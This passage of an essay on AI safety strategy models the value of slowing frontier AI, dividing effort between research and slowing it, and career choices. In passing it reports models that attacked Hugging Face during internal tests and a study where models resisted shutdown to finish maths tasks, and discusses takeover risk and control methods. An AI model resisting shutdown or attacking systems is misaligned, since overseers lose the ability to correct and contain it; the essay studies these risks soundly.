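Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also present the opposing view, that safety research depends mainly on progress in frontier AI. Results from weak models often fail to carry over to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. This is a good reason to doubt that an extra year with a weak model is worth as much as an extra year with a strong one. But researchers would still be able to study every model on the way to AGI during a slowdown, and they would have longer with each one.

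They also argue that much safety research is useful only if somebody can stop development. Carlsmith (2026), who now works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this ability "capability restraint". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he lists it as one of three things that developing advanced AI safely depends on, along with safety progress and risk evaluation. A test that shows a model is dangerous achieves little if the lab can't hold the model back. Control methods also work only up to some level of capability, so a lab that relies on them has to be able to stop before it passes that level.

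A newcomer who expects an all-out race therefore has some reason to prefer work that makes a model safer over work that measures how dangerous it is. But good evidence of danger could persuade people to end the race, so giving up on measurement entirely would be a mistake.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify how slowing development changes the value of research. Gan models the period between an automated coder and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control.

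The hazard is the rate per month at which the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of *H* gives

P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%. In Gan's main scenario, developing at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

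Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model that nobody understands yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. A slowdown leaves step hazard the same but adds state hazard, because each model is in use for longer.

Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that grows with research and lowers the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. In a scenario where a lab spends 5% of its compute on safety, a month of this research removes 8.3% of all subsequent hazard.

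Now suppose the lab stops advancing for a short time and then carries on exactly as it would have done. The cumulative hazard saved per month of delay is

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of the model already in use. At the start of the period, this comes to 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. One month's pause therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. If the lab moves the compute it was using for capability research into safety during the pause, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast. The month then saves 0.255 and brings the risk down to about 68%.

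Later pauses are worth less. Here are the results of Gan's equations for a lab that keeps its usual safety share:

| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month's learning | Added by a month's waiting | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

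A month of delay becomes less valuable over time because there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to reduce and the model in use during the delay is more dangerous. The second reason matters more. Between months 12 and 17, the benefit of learning falls by about half, while the risk from waiting grows tenfold. The net value of another month turns negative just before month 16, or between months 16 and 17 if the freed compute goes to safety.

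A lab with a dangerous model in month 17 could still benefit from waiting before moving on to the next one if it could switch the model off. The formula assumes that the model keeps running during the pause, and switching it off would make the state hazard much lower. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable AI arrives, for example because people still control it and it helps them align its successors. If the danger continued, knowledge gained later could protect more.

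### When delay and research help each other

One proposal in Gan's comparison would cut capability research to 7.7% of a lab's compute, making development take 30 months instead of 18. If safety research produces no knowledge, this slowdown raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend more months with each dangerous model.

A twelve-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research were useless. The lab's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits, so it later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This result is fragile because it assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. Critics of pauses worry about this kind of sudden progress from unused compute, which they call an overhang.

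We can also use Gan's equations to compare the value of better research methods with and without a pause. Suppose new methods make safety research 10% more productive throughout. They lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 70% without a pause, and from 40% to about 33% with a twelve-month pause at the start. The reduction is larger with the pause because, without it, so much danger remains that a catastrophe would probably happen even with the new methods.

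The result reverses if the danger is smaller. Gan also considers a 25% risk at full speed, which the same pause would cut to 10%. The better methods then lower the risk from 25% to 22% without the pause, but only from 10% to 8% with it. So delay and research make each other more valuable when catastrophe is likely, but partly substitute for each other when it is fairly unlikely. Someone who thinks product safety will nearly be enough shouldn't expect a slowdown to make their research more valuable, except by giving them time to finish it.

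### More safety research without delay

A lab could also take compute for safety research from customers instead of from capability research, which would keep every model on its original schedule. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates what happens to the risk if customers lose 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the lab does more of the extra safety research early, when it protects against more of the danger ahead, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous scenario.

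That is a large improvement without any delay, but extra compute has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns from watching the models it has released. More chips wouldn't increase that kind of learning, but a slowdown would give the lab more time for it.

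The difference is larger when several labs compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs that each gain from being first but bear only part of the danger they create. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety would reduce the risk from 75% to 53.6%. Limiting all three labs' capability research to the level that maximises their joint payoff would reduce it to 4.1% and lengthen the 18 months to 69.

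A lab that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partway. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that a lab that waits may lose customers, investors and its best researchers to its rivals. She also points out that existing models could keep running during a slowdown, and researchers could keep studying them.

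I wouldn't take the 4.1% seriously as a forecast. In the model, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard, from the first month to the 69th, so by the end safety knowledge alone would have made every model nearly 400 times less dangerous. Real researchers would probably solve the easier problems first and then get stuck on some of the harder ones.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

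All three are working papers dated November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of the output. Readers could be more confident in the results if another economist had reproduced them.

The inputs are a bigger problem because the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts assume much faster progress than most. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have reported medians of only 5% to 10% for this kind of outcome.

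Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, either. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside assessors and government limits on risk would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan gets the 8.3% by treating that system as though it were a twelve-month pause at the start and calculating how productive safety research would have to be to cause that fall. The value the model gives to a month of delay therefore comes largely from the original judgement that a year of extra care would be valuable.

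The model is also based on compute and has no variable for the number of researchers or how long they take to train. A new researcher wouldn't add to a lab's compute but might make its research more productive, and the model can't be used to estimate how much one person would add.

Still, the model helps show how the answer depends on the productivity of safety research. Gan considers a regulator who promises to limit the danger from each of the three companies to about 1.6% a month and to limit the delay to twelve months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule. If the regulator knows only that the research is at least 69% as productive, it can keep both under one policy, but customers lose 13% of their services over five years. If the regulator can be sure that the research is at least as productive as Gan assumes,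 that loss falls to 4.1%.

Good evidence about safety methods could make a slowdown less burdensome and easier to agree on. Researchers could help by measuring how much a method reduces dangerous behaviour and how much of that benefit remains in the next, stronger model. This work seems neglected and doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first, although researchers would have to find a measurable substitute for the chance of catastrophe.

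### Whether to pause early or late

Gan summarises four options that the AI Futures Project has proposed for slowing frontier labs. A lab could stop improving its models for a while and use all its compute to serve customers. It could be required to reserve minimum shares of its compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. It could be allowed to use only older models, perhaps nine months behind its best, for AI research. Or outside assessors could enforce a limit on the existential risk that each company creates, for example 1% a month.

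These options would have quite different effects on safety research. If a paused lab gives all the freed compute to customers, safety knowledge in Gan's model grows at half its usual speed, so the first month reduces cumulative hazard by only about 0.057. Moving that compute into safety would reduce it by more than four times as much. People who support a pause for the sake of safety research therefore have reason to care where the compute goes.

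In his case for pacing, Amodei argues that slower progress could give people another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing, and that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risk from AI very small. A year or two might be enough if that claim is right, but not if the remaining problem is as hard as P versus NP.

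Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* brought many of these ideas to a wide audience, would save the pause for later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people have 40 years left to live without it and 1,400 years with it. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if

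(1 − risk of everyone dying) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

That calculation compares building AGI now with never building it. When Bostrom allows people to wait for safety to improve, the best delay depends on how fast it improves. If progress is very fast, they don't need to wait long, and if it is very slow, most of them would die before waiting did much good. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

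Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and much slower after that. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

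In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, it is best to pause at the beginning. Gan and Bostrom disagree mostly about how safety knowledge grows. Gan assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that early knowledge works just as well on later models. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge stops working, the best start for a twelve-month pause moves to about month nine. Waiting until then lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. Even then, pausing too early would be a small mistake in Gan's model. The mistake could be larger if, as Bostrom warns, people decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again.

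Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in the risk of extinction. His plan also depends on a lab keeping control of AGI while studying it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests, so a pause before deployment would not have prevented the attack.

If Bostrom is right about the timing, researchers should prepare for that short period now. They could build tests and monitors that work on an unfamiliar model within days, and agree in advance on what results would justify a longer pause. He finds that tests improve the outcome only if the people in charge act on the results, launching quickly after good results and waiting longer after bad ones.

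Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of learning from human feedback and now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks we should probably slow down now rather than rely on stopping later (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The slowdown would last until security, governance and risk management are good enough for people to stop when necessary. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if we build AI as quickly and easily as we can. His position on timing seems the stronger one because, although a late pause may well be more productive per month, people can't use it if they have never learned how to stop.

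Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares this worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks the risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about advanced AI if it is as wonderful as its supporters say.

### Dividing effort between research and buying time

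In 2022, some people in the field argued that more of them should try to buy time instead of doing research. The arithmetic is simple. A researcher with *n* months left before transformative AI can contribute *n* months of work. If they could instead delay it by *m* months, all *p* researchers in the field would get that extra time. Buying time therefore produces more research if

*m* × *p* > *n*

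With 600 researchers and five years left, a person would need to delay AI by only about three days.

Very few people could cause even three days of delay. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning a one-year slowdown. Its expected benefit is 1.2 months for each of 600 researchers, or 720 months of research in total. If 50 people worked on the campaign for a year, that would be 14.4 months each, slightly more than the 12 months each could have spent on research. If the campaign took 1,000 people, it would be less than a month each. These are averages, so they don't measure what one more campaigner would add, but the value of campaigning depends heavily on how many people a slowdown requires.

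The formula also leaves out campaigns that do harm. One critic of the 2022 argument thought buying time was one of the best things they personally could do, but expected the world to get a lot worse if more people followed the advice. One of Bostrom's examples of such harm is that a push for a pause might lead AI companies to band together and marginalise the safety researchers who work with them.

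The blogger Scott Alexander has a similar worry about campaigns for labs to stop unilaterally and for their employees to quit. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports working towards a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he thinks humanity will depend on safety work inside companies that take alignment seriously, and these campaigns could damage that work. They might raise *m* a little and lower *p* a lot. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of this. He thinks people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, though he adds that the two sides differ less in practice than it may first appear.

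AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* fairly complains that people tend to respond to enormous difficulties in technical alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but treat difficulties in slowing AI as a reason not to try.

In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (November 2026), LessWrong writers Herd and cousin_it debated how to divide money and effort between the two goals. They exchanged statements privately and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to publish. They convinced each other on many points, and their positions moved much closer together. We might expect this if each kind of work makes the other more useful, though it isn't evidence that either writer was right.

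A small model shows what this implies for the field as a whole. Suppose AGI is five years away, and moving a share *s* of the field from research to slowing AI would delay it by 5 × *s* years. The amount of research done before AGI is then proportional to

(1 − *s*) × (5 + 5*s*)

which is highest when *s* is zero. Moving 10% of the field would add half a year but lose more research than it gained. However, the first people to work on a slowdown probably achieve more than the thousandth. If the delay is 5 × √*s* years instead, the best share is one ninth, or about 11%. The remaining researchers would have 20 months longer and get about 19% more done in total.

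The model is crude, and it treats time as useful only for technical research. Delay also gives governments time to pass laws and labs time to improve their security, which would justify moving more people. If the same people could delay development by only a few months, the best share would be much smaller.

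## Choosing between safety research and other work

Someone who could do technical safety research could usually do something else about AI instead. They could work on policy, public communication or information security, help to run an organisation, bring other people into the field, or keep their present job and donate. All of this work faces the same cut-off date, but some of it takes much less time to enter than research does. These are rough estimates for someone starting at the end of 2026:

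| Work | Entry time | What it needs in order to succeed | If AGI comes within two years | If AGI comes after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Six months to several years | A lab that will use the result | Helps only if the person is nearly ready | Helps, though AI may do much of it by then |
| Policy | Months with government experience, often years without | A political opening and a proposal ready for it | Helps if a crisis forces quick action | Helps a lot, since junior staff have time to rise |
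| Public communication | Weeks to months | An audience and something for it to do | Helps if it reaches decision-makers soon | Helps, but the message needs updating |
| Information security | Months for a professional, years from scratch | Authority to change how a lab works | Helps | Helps, unless AI takes over the work |
| Running organisations | Months | Good projects that lack staff | Helps if the organisation can grow at once | Helps |
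| Building the field | Several months to a year or more | Suitable recruits, and jobs for them | Helps only by recruiting experienced people | Helps most here |
| Donating | Days | Someone who can spend the money well | Helps if they can spend it quickly | Helps, and the donor can also save |

### How the alternatives work

Policy work depends heavily on timing. The Congress elected in November 2026 will sit for two years, which may include the cut-off date. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so even voting together they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such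 as making labs protect their models from theft, and for adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

An experienced congressional aide could help with AI policy straight away. A newcomer may have to move to Washington first, and some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. But policy research can still be useful later. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, wants well-vetted ideas to be ready because nobody can predict when an opening will come. He is head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, which probably provides more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety.

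Public communication has the lowest barrier to entry, but the field neglected it for years. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in AI safety preferred long blog posts and closed-door meetings with people in power. Somebody also has to persuade companies and governments to use what researchers find. In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations and found that advocacy and communication about specific policies were neglected.

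The public may not need much more persuading that AI is moving too fast. Wiblin cites figures showing that 67% of Americans already think so, while 2% think it is moving too slowly. One more person repeating the general warning would add little. A journalist who can explain what a particular bill would require, or which promises a lab has broken, probably adds more.

Information security can stop someone from stealing a model and running it without safeguards, though it can't make the model aligned. Preventing theft also makes it less risky for a careful lab to slow down. Recently, nearly half the AI lab jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills, and few programmes train people for this work. The skills are also useful for containing a lab's own agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. It is hard to predict how long human experts will be needed, since models are now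 very good at hacking.

People who run organisations can increase the output of researchers who are already trained. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that METR had about 30 promising projects and enough staff to start only one or two a quarter. At that rate, starting them all would take roughly four to eight years. A good manager who helped METR hire faster might achieve more than they would by doing their own project.

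Building the field means recruiting, training and placing other people, so it helps only after both the recruiter and the recruit have had time to enter the field. Forethought thinks outreach to students is much less valuable if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. Recruiting people with scarce skills can work faster. In September 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was founding an institute to bring other mathematicians into safety research and hoped to hire 10 to 30 by January.

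Donors need no training, but they need someone who can use the money. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* points out that large funders have covered most of the obvious projects, but political candidates and some partisan organisations can't take certain kinds of institutional money. Small donors still matter there. Other areas are often short of people instead. Coefficient Giving was offering founders of new technical safety projects up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.

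### What the advisers recommend

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* now lists AI governance and policy careers above technical research. The order of a list is weak evidence about which job is better for a particular person, but it fits what Todd said in the interview. He would still like more technical researchers, but when 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers impactful, many said they were short of people for operations, such as management, finance and hiring. He also mentioned communications and policy, and thought people could get into such roles in a couple of months without a background in AI.

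Todd plans around three timelines: one where AGI arrives by 2029, one where progress stalls for decades, and one in between. He doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest. A senior government official may have less influence after the next election, while a new graduate could have much more in ten years. He therefore advises each person to work on the timelines they can affect, which would spread the field's effort across several dates.

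By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours' advice had become much more urgent. On 30 November Rodriguez asked listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week, apply for several jobs before Christmas and spend 2027 on the problem. She thinks the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She recommends three priorities from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects for short timelines: influencing AI companies, policy work that can move very fast, and safety research that can produce useful results quickly.

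Zabel also argues for switching soon. If someone has one year left and takes three months to switch, they have nine useful months. Waiting another month reduces that to eight, a loss of 11%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the year is all anyone will have. With the invented cut-off dates from the earlier worked example, someone who needs three months to switch can expect 6.8 useful years, and a month's delay reduces that by about 1%, or 2% with the probabilities that favour the early dates. So a person who needs until February to sort out their family's health insurance shouldn't feel that they have missed their chance. The better reason to start now is that people who put off such a decision often never make it.

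Rodriguez warns that organisations want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work, and that many who try to switch drop out once they see how much effort it takes. She advises people who want to switch to take a course, write, and build small projects that an employer can look at. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* suggests first looking for a version of one's current job within AI safety. It says that switching would probably hurt a junior academic's prospects in academia, while a tenured professor can write about AI from a secure position.

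All of these advisers have interests that could bias their advice. 80,000 Hours offers career advice and a job board, and advertises that it has helped over 1,000 people move into work on AI risk, so it has a reason to want more people to switch. Coefficient Giving is one of its biggest funders and also funds some of the groups that Rodriguez recommends, as she discloses. 80,000 Hours released Todd's interview the week his careers book came out. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and 80,000 Hours doesn't charge for it, but they are a reason to get a second opinion from someone who decided not to switch.

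The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, has moved furthest away from technical research. After many years of work on alignment theory, it said in late 2020 that its main recent research programme had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy its first priority, communication its second and research its third. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It still planned to support some technical work, but had become more pessimistic that this work would succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer. By September 2026 it was planning a march on Washington that would go ahead only if 100,000 people signed up.

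MIRI needs donations and public attention, and its alarming message may help it get both. But it was giving up its own speciality, which organisations rarely do out of self-interest. Its reasoning mostly depends on its belief that alignment is extremely hard, so someone who thinks product safety is nearly enough has much less reason to copy it. The failure of one theoretical programme is also weak evidence about the prospects of someone who wants to build monitors.

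### Where people are scarce

AI safety can be short of talent and still turn away hundreds of good applicants. An April 2026 review of about three years of published posts on hiring suggests that the field had too few senior researchers to supervise its juniors, so employers looked for people who needed little supervision. Fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, three to four times the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, though some people may do two fellowships and the 600 is probably too low. Many of these programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants.

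Other kinds of work had similar shortages. Generalist jobs in operations and field-building often attracted hundreds of applicants, but almost none met the employer's expectations. Experienced heads of operations who also understood AI safety were especially scarce. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide made grants in AI safety, and they left promising projects unfunded because they had no time to assess them. Policy organisations seemed to want experienced political operators and people with both technical and policy knowledge, but the evidence for this was limited.

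The review's author had been in the field for only four months. Its sources were mostly public posts, many from MATS and Coefficient Giving, plus five interviews with senior operations staff and some informal conversations. So the review is useful for learning what employers complain about, but it doesn't measure how much good another person would do in each job.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, from around 2024, comes closer to such a measurement. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare different goods with one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. Of 61 responses, the blogger kept 50 and discarded 11, mostly because the person had failed a comprehension question. Commenters worked out several ratios from the medians, which imply these values:

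| One additional... | Value in technical researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 |
| Typical technical researcher | 1 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 |

The differences between typical people in different jobs are small, probably smaller than the survey's error. The gap between a typical policy person and an extraordinary one is about twentyfold. If that is even roughly right, being unusually good at a job matters far more than which job a person chooses. One commenter objected that the survey's typical policy person was badly underqualified compared with the researcher, and the extraordinary one badly overqualified, which would exaggerate the gap.

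The respondents were not a random sample of grantmakers, and people who read about alignment may overrate alignment research. A commenter who admitted to being biased towards policy found it implausible that the respondents valued a sizeable improvement in American AI policy at only $8.1 million. The blogger found little difference between the answers of people with policy experience and those with technical experience. But many respondents said they were very unsure of their answers.

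Survey respondents also valued a researcher at a median of $125,000. Another commenter estimated that adding one person to a MATS cohort cost about $20,000 to $25,000. The gap between these figures may overstate the return on training, because respondents were valuing a typical graduate and the next person admitted may be weaker. Training before and after the fellowship also costs money.

### Whether interpretability drew people from better work

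The choice of topic within technical research may matter as much as the choice between research and policy. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had grown from a handful of researchers to a couple of hundred by July 2025. That would be about a third of the technical researchers counted that year. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Wiblin that July that the subject was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Interpretability attracts people because it has good tutorials, beginners can start without much compute, and the idea of understanding an alien mind is romantic.

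Companies can use interpretability to build better products. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* suggests that commercial incentives may therefore direct idealistic people into the field while they believe they are doing pure safety work.

The argument came up again in a discussion started by Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher who wants people in AI safety to choose more ambitious problems. One commenter replied that interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. The commenter also thought the ambitious atmosphere around interpretability had made the research worse, and wished people had been more practical or more careful in their claims. Braun answered that some of the work had a high expected value, although he would not call every new application of sparse autoencoders ambitious.

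Some of the evidence supports the critic. Nanda's team made sparse autoencoders for one family of small models, using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, and later gave the method lower priority. When another group reported that models resisted being shut down, a colleague of Nanda's worked out the reason by reading the chain of thought, without examining the models' internals. The models were treating their maths problems as something they had to finish first, and they stopped resisting when told that allowing the shutdown mattered more.

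But the subject's romantic appeal did harm only if it drew researchers away from better safety work. It did no harm by attracting any people who would otherwise have gone into finance. For the rest, the loss depends on how few people were working on the alternatives. With diminishing returns, moving 50 people from a group of 200 to a group of 50 would probably have been worthwhile, because it would have shrunk the first group by a quarter and doubled the second.

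Amodei has argued that researchers might succeed at interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful, though he is not neutral, since he runs a company with a large interpretability team. Nanda has given up on full understanding and expects a "high chance of medium big deal". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he writes that his team now prefers work that is clearly connected to safety and can be tested on today's models. Some people in the field see this as giving up on solving the actual problem.

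The critic is probably right that too many people spent too long on the most ambitious version of interpretability, but that is a poor reason to avoid the field now. Much of the case for simpler methods relied on readable reasoning, which Astra has made less dependable, and monitors that examine a model's internal activity are one possible replacement. A newcomer with a talent for interpretability should still consider it, but should ask early whether a simpler method would answer the same question.

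### An engineer and an undergraduate with the same forecasts

Suppose a machine-learning engineer accepts the four invented cut-off dates and their probabilities. If they join a testing organisation and their work becomes useful after one year, they can expect 6.05 useful years. If they go into policy instead, they might need a year to learn the subject and find a post, and another before their advice changes a rule. That two-year lag reduces the expected useful years to 5.15.

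So a year of the engineer's policy work would have to be worth 17% more than a year of their research to make up for the delay, or 32% more with the probabilities that favour early dates. People's suitability for the two jobs varies by much more than that. An engineer who likes explaining things to politicians could reasonably choose policy, and one who would hate it would be better off doing research.

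An engineer whom safety organisations want to hire should probably take the job rather than keep their current one and donate. At the survey's price, donating $125,000 a year would be worth one new researcher every year, rather than one in total. But that price is from 2024, and Rodriguez reports that substantial funding is now waiting for good projects while organisations can't find the right people. An engineer who has applied widely without success could do a lot of good as a donor, particularly where large funders can't give.

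The undergraduate has two years of a degree left and is considering a four-year doctorate. If a lab then needs a year to adopt the results, the lag is seven years, which gives a 70% chance of no useful years and an expected 2.4 useful years. A one-year fellowship after graduation would shorten the lag to four years and raise the expected number to 3.8. To make up for the longer lag, the doctorate would have to make the student about 1.6 times as productive, or twice as productive if the early dates are more likely. It would do that for some students, and it also keeps other careers open, which matters to someone who might not end up liking research.

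Given Rodriguez's advice, the student might consider taking 2027 off to work for a campaign or a testing organisation. Doing the doctorate afterwards would delay its results by a year and reduce the expected useful years from it from 2.4 to 2.1. But the student would gain nine months of work in 2027, assuming that finding a job takes three months and the work helps immediately. The year off is therefore worth taking if a month of the student's work now is at least 40% as valuable as a month of their research later.

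That assumes the student finds a job. If the chance is only one in three, the expected gain is three months rather than nine, and the work would have to be 20% more valuable than their later research to justify leaving, which is unlikely for someone halfway through a degree. The student can avoid most of this risk by applying while still enrolled and asking for leave only after getting an offer.
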